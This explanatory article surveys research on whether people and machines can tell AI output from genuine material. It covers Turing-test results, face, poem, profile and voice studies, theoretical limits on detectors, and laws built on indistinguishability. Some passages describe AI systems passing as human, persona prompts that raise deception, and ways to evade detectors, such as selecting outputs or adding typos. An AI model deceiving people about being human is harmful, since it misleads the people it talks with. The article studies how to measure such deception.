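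Temtsin and colleagues propose using the imitation game as a "red flag" for systems that could take advantage of people. They note that no established methods exist for evaluating how well chatbots can deceive. To turn the proposal into a rule, a developer would need to specify the judges, the length of the conversation, the result that raises the flag, and what happens next.

The burden of proof would also have to change. A developer who claims that a model passes should have to show that people cannot tell it from a human, while one who wants to release a model without safeguards against impersonation should have to show that they can. If the rule for release required evidence that interrogators would pick the model as the human less than 30 per cent of the time, ELIZA would meet it in the 15-minute games, where the interval for its win rate runs from about 11 to 26 per cent. A small, inconclusive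 test would leave the safeguards in place, so the developer would have a reason to recruit more judges.

Such a test would also need the most convincing prompt the evaluators could find, because a fraudster could write a persona too. GPT-4.5 won 28 per cent of its games against undergraduates without a persona and 69 per cent with one.

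## Why is some AI output judged more real than the genuine thing?

Hyperrealism occurs when people judge AI output to be genuine more often than they do genuine material. In Jones and Bergen's study, for example, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

### Seeing a difference but giving it the wrong name

The interrogators were right in only 27 per cent of these games. In a two-alternative forced choice, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), so:

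d′ = √2 × z(27%) ≈ 1.41 × (−0.61) ≈ −0.87

The negative d′ means that GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the interrogators than the people did. Its size is about the same as in Ivory and colleagues' test of faces, where d′ was +0.85, but the judges in that test were mostly right. If every interrogator had given the opposite answer, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

These interrogators therefore took GPT-4.5 for a human, but they did see a difference between it and real people. Headlines that describe such a system as "indistinguishable" from people are inaccurate.

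Interrogators may have found GPT-4.5's persona more convincing than human witnesses who had none, so the difference they noticed may not be one between machines and people in general. A negative d′ shows that two particular sets of material seem different to judges, and some of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the human set.

### White faces

Miller and colleagues coined the term "AI hyperrealism" in 2023. They began with data from Nightingale and Farid, who had asked 315 people to judge real faces and faces made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Participants judged 69.5 per cent of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2 per cent of the real White faces. The effect did not appear for faces of other races, where participants judged 50.5 per cent of AI faces and 51.3 per cent of real faces to be human.

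Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces, one at a time, to 124 White adults in the United States. The participants judged 65.9 per cent of the AI faces and 51.1 per cent of the real ones to be human, with an average d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged AI were real.

The proposed explanation starts with StyleGAN2's training data, in which about 69 per cent of the faces were White. Psychologists often describe faces as points in an imaginary space with the average face at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. A generator that favours the most common patterns in its training data should produce faces closer to the centre than real faces are, especially for the group that appears most often in that data. White AI faces would then look unusually typical.

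To test this, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces, each on one of 14 qualities, without telling them that some faces were artificial. As predicted, the AI faces looked more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones.

Such a difference can mislead judges only if they misinterpret it. A quality makes AI faces look human when AI faces have more of it than real faces do and judges take it as a sign of a real person. The table shows how this worked for six of the qualities.

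| Quality | AI faces, compared with real faces | What judges took it to mean | Effect on judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-proportioned | More | Human | Misled them |
| Familiar | More | Human | Misled them |
| Memorable | Less | AI | Misled them |
| Attractive | More | AI | Helped them |
| Symmetrical | More | AI | Helped them |
| Average | More | Nothing | None |

Facial proportions caused most of the judges' mistakes. Judges correctly treated attractiveness as a sign that a face was AI-generated. Averageness is central to the training-data explanation, but ordinary judges did not use it as a cue, although Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers seem to. The training data may therefore explain why the AI faces differed from real ones, but not why people mistook the difference for a sign that a face was real.

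The ratings also leave about half of the effect unexplained. In the statistical model, the total effect of a face's being real on how often people judged it human was −0.41, and −0.22 of this remained after accounting for all 14 qualities, although Miller and colleagues describe the qualities as explaining most of the effect. Even so, a computer program using only the human ratings sorted the faces with 94 per cent accuracy, so people could see enough to tell the faces apart but used that information badly.

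### The same faces in different pairs

*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026), a poster for the Vision Sciences Society, reports that the same faces produced different amounts of hyperrealism in two studies, which suggests that the effect does not come only from the images. The real faces were poor-quality webcam pictures, and the AI faces, made with ChatGPT-4o, roughly imitated that look. In one study, 68 people saw pairs of faces that differed in race and gender. In the other, 101 people saw the same faces in pairs matched on both.

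Most people in both studies took the AI faces for real, and they did so significantly more often when the two faces in a pair were of the same race and gender. The effect was not limited to White faces. Gauthier's explanation is that the AI face's more polished look stands out in matched pairs. People noticed the polish but took it as a sign of a real photograph. Most had a high absolute d′ (its size, ignoring the minus sign), which means they separated the two kinds of face well, but they labeled them the wrong way round.

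The two studies had different participants, which may explain part of the change. Webcam pictures are also an unusual standard for real faces. Kim and colleagues' portrait test also used ChatGPT-4o for some of its AI portraits, and people were right 85 per cent of the time. A generator can therefore produce hyperrealism in one experiment and fairly obvious fakes in another, depending partly on which photographs its images are compared with.

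Faces from the StyleGAN family do not always produce the effect either. *Discriminating between Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Pagan-Maldonado, Muntunga and Duffy, 2026) showed 24 real and 24 StyleGAN faces to 400 people, who judged them correctly 65 per cent of the time. Miller and colleagues had made their test harder by removing AI faces with obvious faults and matching each remaining one to a similar photograph. People may also have learned more about AI faces since 2023.

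Training data alone cannot explain the effect, because the effect changes even when the faces stay the same. Training data may still contribute, since StyleGAN2 may well have made White faces look especially typical.

### Poems that readers like too much

Readers can also mistake AI poems for human work more often than they recognise poems by well-known poets as human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people read ten poems without being told who wrote them. Five were by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot, and five were ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of other poets. Readers judged the AI poems to be human 61 per cent of the time and the human poems 55 per cent of the time.

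Readers also liked the AI poems more, giving them an average rating of 5.30 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for the human poems. Each extra point made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge a poem human, whoever had written it. If this also applies to differences between poems, the gap in ratings should have made the AI poems about 13 percentage points more likely to be judged human. The actual difference was 6 percentage points, so readers may also have noticed some signs of AI authorship, but not enough to outweigh the effect of liking the AI poems more.

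Liking a poem may make readers think that a person wrote it, but thinking that a person wrote it could also make them like it more. Other participants rated the same poems 0.81 points higher when told that a named poet had written them than when told that an AI had. This is close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that readers judged human and poems they judged AI. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, although readers rated the poems before guessing the author.

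Liking does not always produce hyperrealism. Chen and colleagues also analysed a blog's online test, in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures. People who chose a picture as their favourite judged it human-made 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for everyone else judging the same pictures. But AI pictures were only slightly more popular than human ones, so liking raised the number of "human" answers for both kinds. In signal detection terms, it mostly moved the criterion. People still judged human-made pictures to be human-made more often than AI pictures (63 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent). Liking can make people judge AI work human more often than human work only when they like the AI work much more.

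Smaller poetry experiments give mixed results. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers judged 54 per cent of AI poems and 42.5 per cent of human poems to be human. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only 80 judgments of human poems. The paper also gives a much higher error rate for human poems elsewhere. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) found no hyperrealism. Its 50 readers judged 52 per cent of AI poems and 54 per cent of human poems to be human, but each saw only six poems, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as Porter and Machery's.

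### Typos, warmth and family

People also misjudge ordinary prose. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written profiles for dating, job-hunting or renting out a room. Accuracy in the three main experiments was only 50 to 52 per cent, even though the language models were much weaker than today's.

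Participants correctly judged that nonsensical or repetitive profiles were more likely to be by AI. But they also associated warmth, family stories and the word "I" with human authors. Family stories and the first person were about equally common in both kinds of profile, so those two clues added errors without helping.

Typos and bad grammar caused a different mistake. Some participants took them as a sign of a fallible human, and others as a sign of a poor AI. On average, participants were slightly more likely to call a profile with grammatical problems AI, although such profiles were more often written by humans. Errors were therefore a useful clue to human writing in these profiles, but anyone could defeat it by asking a model to make spelling mistakes.

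The participants' accuracy was close to chance because the good and bad clues they used roughly cancelled out. They could have done better by using fewer clues. A simple rule labelled a profile as AI if at least one reader in a separate group had found it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8 per cent of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these mistakes by training a program to predict which profiles people would judge human and using it to select AI profiles. New participants judged 65.7 per cent of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.6 per cent of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7 per cent of real ones. The difference between selected and real profiles corresponds to a d′ of about −0.36. The selected profiles did not come from better language models, so a deceiver who knows what people expect a human to sound like can produce hyperrealism just by choosing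 among a generator's outputs.

### Voices: realistic but not hyperrealistic

Lavan and colleagues expected to find hyperrealism in voice clones but did not. When they mixed clones, generic AI voices and real speakers in one test, listeners judged 70 per cent of the clones and 72 per cent of the real voices to be human. Some clones sounded more real than the person they imitated, but others sounded much less real, so there was no overall effect.

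The results for the generic voices show that a voice can have a quality people like without being judged human. Before anyone mentioned AI, listeners rated these voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100, but they later judged them human only about half as often.

*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found that listeners who had not been told which voices were artificial were more likely to rate the AI voices as human than the real human voices, an effect called hyperrealism. The paper suggests that a calm synthetic voice suits a mindfulness exercise, and so may seem more natural there than when reading an unrelated sentence.

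The table compares the main results. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the overall percentages.

| Study | Material | AI items judged human | Genuine items judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | White faces | 66% | 51% | −0.49 |
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | Other faces | 51% | 51% | ≈0 |
| Chen and colleagues, reanalysis | Poems | 61% | 55% | ≈−0.15 |
| *Creating a digital poet* | Poems | 52% | 54% | ≈+0.05 |
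| Jakesch and colleagues | Profiles, ordinary | 52% | 52% | ≈0 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Profiles, selected to seem human | 66% | 52% | ≈−0.36 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones, mixed test | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |

### Would feedback reverse the labels?

A judge with a strongly negative d′ already sees a difference between AI output and the genuine thing but reads it backwards. Telling her so might quickly improve her accuracy, but it wouldn't help a judge who sees no difference.

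Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study who were told the right answer after each profile were still right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Reversing their answers would not have helped, because their d′, a measure of how well they could tell AI-written profiles from human ones, was close to zero to begin with. To improve, they would have had to work out which of their many clues to drop.

Training on faces has worked better. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people. Without training, they performed below chance on StyleGAN2 faces. After learning which features to look at and then practicing, they performed above chance, and still did 20 days later.

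Gray and colleagues found that untrained people of ordinary ability did worse than chance at telling real faces from AI ones even when they saw one of each side by side, so a habit of answering "real" was not the cause. The researchers trained other participants by pointing out faults such as badly drawn hair or a missing incisor, then giving them feedback on 20 practice faces. Trained participants did significantly better than untrained ones.

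In both cases, people learned what to look for during training. This may have given them new clues instead of correcting the old ones, so neither result shows that feedback alone would reverse the labels. A cleaner test would limit feedback to whether each answer was right and use AI faces without visible faults.

Some people may correct themselves without help. In the study with matched pairs, Gauthier found that people with good general object recognition learned the correct labels faster during the test, although nobody told them the answers. Most people outside a laboratory have less chance to learn, because they seldom find out that a profile picture they accepted was fake. They may not feel less sure when they are wrong, either. In Miller and colleagues' study, 59 per cent of participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

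### What this means for a threshold at 50 per cent

A 50 per cent threshold can mean that people must judge at least half of the AI items to be genuine. This is a poor test of whether people can tell the difference, because it ignores how often they judge the genuine items to be genuine. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, people judged 54 per cent of the AI poems to be human, but only 42.5 per cent of the human poems, so the human poems would fail the test. The result for AI items also depends on what else is in the test. Listeners judged 58 per cent of Lavan and colleagues' voice clones to be human when they heard only clones and real voices, but 70 per cent when the test also included less convincing generic voices.

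Indistinguishability can also mean that judges are right no more than half the time. GPT-4.5 easily passes by this definition, but it may not keep passing. If interrogators learned to reverse their answers, its win rate would fall from 73 to 27 per cent without any change to the model. Reversing answers would not affect the result for a system that judges identify half the time because they see no difference. An evaluator can check for this weakness by giving judges feedback and retesting them on new material.

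An average accuracy of exactly 50 per cent can hide the same problem. Suppose half the judges have a d′ of +0.87 and the other half have a d′ of −0.87. In a forced choice, the first half are right 73 per cent of the time and the second half 27 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent even though every judge sees a difference.

Averaging the absolute values of d′ would reveal this, but guessing also produces values above and below zero. People who guessed on 20 AI and 20 genuine items in a yes/no task would have an average absolute d′ of about 0.3. An evaluator therefore has to compare the judges' average with the average expected from guessing on a test of the same length.

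## If people cannot tell, is there still a difference to find?

When judges score at chance, the human and AI material may really be alike, or the judges may be missing a difference that another observer could find. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues call it a failure of encoding when AI output carries no trace of its source, so that every possible observer would have to guess, and a failure of readout when the trace is there but the judge overlooks or misreads it. The judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games showed a failure of readout, since they responded to a difference but labelled it the wrong way round.

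Human accuracy near 50 per cent could mean either that there is no difference to find or that people miss one that exists. To tell which, someone has to show the same material to a different kind of observer.

### The same answers, judged by people and machines

Zhao and colleagues collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about eight short stories in which characters deceive, tease or misunderstand each other. They kept only correct answers, so nobody could identify the AI by a mistake about the story. They then paired each AI answer with a human answer about the same story and showed the pairs to 3,824 people, who judged one pair each. Half had to pick the AI answer and half the human one.

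GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the sources apart using twelve features of the writing, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition.

| Judge | Pairs with GPT-4 answers | Pairs with GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI answer | d′ = 1.36 | d′ = 0.77 |
| People picking the human answer | d′ = 1.10 | d′ = 0.27 |
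| The same GPT model picking the AI answer | d′ = 0.79 | d′ = 2.09 |
| The same GPT model picking the human answer | d′ = −1.11 | d′ = 2.01 |
| Classifier | 98.3% right | 92.5% right |

The researchers calculated each of these d′ values from only eight judgments of a pair, and their correction for perfect scores limits each value to about 2.56. The values are therefore not on the same scale as those from other experiments, and GPT-5 as a judge came fairly close to the highest possible score.

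The classifier's small decline suggests that GPT-5's answers differ somewhat less from human answers than GPT-4's did. People's scores fell much further, partly because they still relied on length. This had helped them identify GPT-4's answers, which were longer than human ones, but GPT-5's were not. Judges made little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typos, the features that now best separated its answers from human ones. People who often used chatbots did rely on those features when they had to pick the AI answer, and they scored higher.

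GPT-4's score was negative because it tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. As a result, it was usually wrong when asked to find the human.

The classifier had an advantage over the people because it learned from labelled answers, while each person made a single judgment without feedback. Its accuracy is evidence that the trace exists, but we can't infer much from it about how well people could do with practice. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it was judging its own writing.

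The trace may be easy to remove. Typos and punctuation separated GPT-5, which had no instruction to imitate anyone, from volunteers typing into an online form. It would be harder to tell the two apart this way if the model were told to leave in a few mistakes, or if the people proofread.

In its explanations, GPT-5 gave an analytical tone, easy readability and plenty of detail as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated all three as signs of a human. People would therefore not have learned how to match it from its explanations.

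### Machines that see more than young adults

Machine judges went from matching young adults on portraits to outperforming them within about four weeks. In June 2026, Kim and colleagues tested 14 vision–language models, which process both images and text. The most accurate had a d′ of about 2.4, level with adults in their twenties, who averaged 2.33 on portraits from the same collection. Among five models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.13 and Claude Fable 5 reached 3.41. Both confidence intervals lie entirely above the young adults' average.

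Each model favoured one answer, though. GPT-5.6 Sol leaned towards "real" (c = +0.44), and Claude Fable 5's stronger lean towards "AI" removed most of its advantage. With equal numbers of photographs and AI portraits, a neutral judge with a d′ of 3.41 would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6 per cent, about the same as adults in their twenties. A judge who separates the two kinds of picture very well can still fail at readout by putting the cut-off in the wrong place.

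The models' answers were also unstable. Each model received four labelled example portraits before the test, as the human participants had. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits. Some of these changes were random variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1 per cent over five of these runs but scored 84.5 per cent in one of them.

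Four of the 19 models were less accurate than people in their sixties. Fifteen of the 19 found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to identify than Imagen 3's, as people did, which suggests that ChatGPT-4o's portraits contain weaker signs of AI generation for both people and models. Some models may also have seen the portraits during training, because the files had been online since August 2025 and the human study's public data release shows which ones are AI-generated. That would raise their scores without making them better at recognizing AI-generated portraits they hadn't seen before.

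### A trace in the brain

A listener's brain may register some of the difference between a cloned voice and a real one without changing her answer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang and colleagues played 30 native speakers of Mandarin sentences from three real speakers and two kinds of clone. Listeners could barely detect the better clones, which the researchers had tuned to each speaker's voice. The listeners' d′ for these clones was 0.27 before training and 0.34 after twelve minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI", but the increase was not statistically significant.

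The sounds did differ. Speech rises and falls in loudness several times a second, and the faster fluctuations were stronger in the human recordings than in the clones. The researchers used electrodes on the scalp to measure how closely each listener's brain activity followed the changes in loudness. Before training, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of speech. After training, they found differences at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds.

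This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that the brain can separate AI speech from human speech when the listener cannot. The test compared all three kinds of speech at once, so some of the difference may be between the two kinds of clone. Two other analyses of the same recordings found no difference. In one, a classifier did no better than chance at identifying the kind of speech from brain activity.

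*Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices* gives clearer evidence of a difference. Participants concentrated on memorising speakers' names while they heard real voices and clones of them. A classifier could use their brain activity to distinguish the two within 134 to 176 milliseconds, but needed more than a second to distinguish a confident tone from a doubtful one. The difference between real and cloned voices appeared well before the brain activity reflected intonation, although listeners often say that they recognise AI voices by their flat intonation.

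Neither experiment shows that listeners unconsciously know a voice is fake, because brains also respond differently to two genuine speakers. A difference in brain activity means that some of the trace reached the brain, but the listener would still have to learn which response goes with "AI".

### A limit on every detector

The total variation distance (TV) between an AI's writing and people's writing limits how well any observer can tell them apart. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that the AI produces a text in the set and the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if the two sources behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. If 60 per cent of an AI's posts and 40 per cent of people's posts contain a dash, and the posts differ in no other way, the TV is 0.2.

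Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if a text could have come from either source, the best anyone can do is name the likelier one and accept being wrong some of the time. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. That rate is 40 per cent in the example, so no method can do better than a judge who answers "AI" whenever she sees a dash and is right 60 per cent of the time.

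A similar limit applies to the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals a detector's accuracy in a two-alternative forced choice. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Sadasivan and colleagues prove in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that for any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof is geometric. At any cut-off, a detector's hit rate H can exceed its false-alarm rate F by at most TV. The ROC curve plots H against F in a unit square, so it cannot rise above the line H = F + TV. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the square. Two of the triangle's sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. The curve cannot enter the triangle, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which expands to the formula above.

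With TV = 0.2, the triangle has an area of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, and the AUROC is at most 0.68.

| TV | Best possible accuracy, equal numbers | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

Detection is harder when false accusations would do serious harm and so must be rare. A university might want to catch 90 per cent of AI essays while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of students' own work. That requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, but acknowledge that TV is extremely hard to estimate from a limited number of texts.

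### Why more samples help

The limit depends on what the observer sees, so an observer who sees more can do better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account that may belong to a bot. One post may reveal very little, but an investigator can usually read many.

Suppose she answers "AI" when most of the posts contain a dash. A single post would give her the right answer 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time with 25 posts and about 98 per cent with 101, because chance is much less likely to mislead her across many posts than in one. Treated as one observation, the 25 posts have a TV much higher than the 0.2 for a single post.

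A smaller difference takes more posts to find. If 55 per cent of the AI's posts and 45 per cent of people's contain a dash, the TV is 0.1, and she needs about 101 posts to be right 84 per cent of the time. Halving the TV has roughly quadrupled the number of posts. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same pattern more generally, showing that the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV². With enough independent samples, detection is possible for any TV above zero. Real posts help less if they repeat each other, because the tenth version of the same advertisement adds little.

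An interrogator can also choose what to ask. Schnell points out that a detector has to work with a finished essay, while Turing's interrogator can follow up a strange answer or return to an earlier claim. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which every genuine member of a group knows a password. An impostor might pass in any amount of ordinary conversation but fail as soon as the judge asks for the password.

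### What a judge's failure can prove

A judge's failure to tell human and AI texts apart doesn't prove that there is no difference, although success proves that there is one. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) expresses this using total variation distance (TV). If a classifier is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts, then TV must be at least 2*a* − 1. At 80 per cent accuracy, TV is at least 0.6, but at 50 per cent the lower bound is zero, which holds for any two distributions.

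Zhao and colleagues' classifier chose between paired answers, so the AUROC limit applies to its accuracy. Its accuracy of 92.5 per cent is possible only if (1 − TV)²/2 is at most 0.075, which means the TV between human and GPT-5 answers is at least 0.61. This assumes that the classifier would do equally well on new answers. People's weak results on the same pairs could not have shown a gap that large.

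Proving that no difference is encoded in the output is much harder, because it means ruling out every observer. Mitropolsky and colleagues note that a tester would have to compare the two sources in every possible context, and there are infinitely many. In practice, a researcher can only report which observers failed to find a difference and what resources they had.

Finding a difference between two collections of text is also not the same as identifying who wrote a particular text. Some people write more like an AI than others do. Garland considers students whose writing has a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.05 from an AI's. Any detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75 per cent of the essays these students write themselves. If one student in ten writes this way, such a detector will wrongly flag at least 7.5 per cent of all honest essays.

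Schnell recounts a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3 per cent of the essays AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. The detectors were responding to predictable wording, which is a real difference between texts but has more than one cause. Other researchers built detectors for a single standardised exam and reported near-perfect results without a bias against non-native speakers, so the problem depends on the detector and the writers.

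### Whose failure counts?

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) compares the Turing test to a coin toss. A toss is random enough for two friends deciding who goes first. But if one of them had sensors to measure the coin's motion and a computer fast enough to predict how it would land, the other would refuse to play, even though the coin had not changed.

A human-indistinguishability threshold measures whether a particular group of people, with a given amount of material and experience, can tell AI output from human output. If they can't, a stronger observer still might, such as a newer model, a person who uses chatbots every day, or an investigator with a hundred posts instead of one. That would disprove the broader claim that the output is indistinguishable, but not the original finding about the people who took the test.

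Someone worried about deception can reply that people are the observers who matter. A fraudster with a cloned voice has to fool the person who answers the phone, and a trace that only a laboratory can find will not protect that person. Yang and colleagues compare cloned speech to metamers, colours that look identical to people although the light is physically different. A television can show a convincing lemon without reproducing the light that a real lemon reflects, because the two only have to look the same to the viewer.

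A classifier that can identify a synthetic voice does not refute the claim that the voice will fool ordinary listeners. But the relevant listener may have a tool, such as a phone that warns her about suspected clones. Results from people tested without such a tool would then understate her protection, provided she can trust the warnings.

That condition is hard to meet. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flags 23 per cent of real portraits, so if one portrait in a hundred were AI-generated, only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be right. People would have good reason to ignore the warnings, and would then be judging portraits by eye again.

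## Which laws and platform rules depend on whether people can tell?

Several legislators and platforms have written rules that apply to AI output only if people would take it for real or could not tell it from the real thing. These rules judge realism by human viewers rather than by detectors, but they name different viewers, so a fake video that deceives one person in five may need a label under one rule and not be covered by another.

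### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

In the United States, the wording goes back to laws on sexual images of children. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban from images made with real children to any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Taken literally, "appears to be" covered far more than computer-made images, including a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology, or a Hollywood film if a jury believed that an adult actor in it was under 18.

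The government argued that virtual images were almost indistinguishable from illegal ones. The Court replied that lawful speech does not lose its protection "merely because it resembles" unlawful speech. It had allowed a ban on real images because they record the abuse of a child, but virtual images record no crime. The government also argued that even experts might struggle to tell the two apart, making it hard to prosecute people who had used real children. The Court ruled that this did not justify banning lawful images to catch unlawful ones.

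Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the second argument might succeed one day. The government had not cited any acquittal based on the claim that the images were computer-generated. He wrote that Congress should be free to pass a narrower law if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child.

Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented and would have upheld the 1996 law by reading it narrowly. He relied on a Senate report that described the target as images "virtually indistinguishable to unsuspecting viewers" from unretouched photographs. Congress used similar words in the PROTECT Act of 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, the ban now covers a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor, meaning that "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows an actual minor. The definition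 excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

Despite the word "indistinguishable", the 2003 definition depends on whether an ordinary person would take the image for real. If she were as suspicious as the viewer of the factory fire, she wouldn't take even a flawless fake for real, and it would fall outside the definition. The Senate report's phrase "unsuspecting viewers" would have avoided this problem, but the definition doesn't include it. The new wording also deals with the Court's concern about paintings, but not with its main objection, that a convincing image made without a child records no crime.

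### The TAKE IT DOWN Act's reasonable person

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it indistinguishable from an authentic depiction of the individual. The Act does not define "indistinguishable" or specify whether the viewer has an authentic depiction for comparison, how long she looks, or whether anyone has warned her that what she sees may be fake. These details can change whether she can tell, since fakes are easier to spot beside an authentic depiction than alone.

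The phrase "as a whole" could help either side. A prosecutor can argue that one misshapen finger does not matter if the picture looks real overall. A defendant can argue that the whole picture includes a watermark reading "AI-generated", so any reasonable person would know it is not authentic. If a court accepted the defendant's argument, someone could avoid the offence by labelling the fake, even though the person in it never consented.

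Publishing a digital forgery carries up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and up to three if it depicts a minor. For an adult, the prosecution must also show, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the government must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Realism is one of those elements, so jurors who are unsure whether a reasonable person could tell the forgery from a real image should acquit. Because the Act has a separate offence for genuine intimate images, with slightly different conditions, a prosecutor who charges someone with publishing a forgery must prove both that software produced the picture and that it looks like a real photograph.

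Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. It is unclear whether this covers forgeries, because the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress used a separate term for forgeries in the criminal provisions, which suggests the removal section excludes them, but also defined a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which suggests it includes them. If "intimate visual depiction" covers computer-made images in general, platforms might have to remove even fakes that look artificial.

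Platforms may not spend much time judging how real an image looks, because the Act gives them only 48 hours to act and shields them if they remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful.

In the first conviction under the Act, a Columbus man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced in April 2026. His plea meant that no jury had to decide how a reasonable person would have interpreted the pictures, so the case did not test the definition. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* gives his sentence as 15 years. One offence under the Act carries at most three years, so the other crimes probably account for most of his sentence.

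### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A Minnesota law in force since 1 August 2026 applies a realism test to companies that supply AI services that "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. Under the definition quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), the altered image must show an intimate part that the original did not, and be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the part belongs to that individual. Fines can reach $500,000 per violation.

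This test depends on what a person would believe and doesn't involve comparing the image with a genuine photograph. It is also harder to apply in advance than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's test, because a court can look at a published forgery, while a tool's supplier has to predict whether images that don't exist yet will convince a reasonable person.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot and its image generator, sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. Minnesota replied that the realism wording already protects parody and satire. In American defamation law, parody is something that nobody could reasonably take as a statement of fact, so a reasonable person would not believe it. The argument works for a crude caricature. It is weaker for a photorealistic image that somebody posts as a joke, because the joke may lie entirely in the caption, which the supplier of the tool never sees.

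The court has not yet ruled on that argument. It refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Judge Donovan Frank left the First Amendment questions for later, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favoured the state (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). He also counted it against xAI that the company sued almost three months after the governor signed the law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The order does not address how realistic an image has to be.

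### Two audiences in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two tests that depend on what people can perceive, each based on a different hypothetical viewer. Both have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them. A company that breaks the transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

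A chatbot provider must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's standard for what counts as obvious comes from EU consumer law, where the "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Providers must first work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target group who could foreseeably come across it. They must then consider how much an average member of that audience would notice. The Commission expects a purely professional audience to notice more than the general public does.

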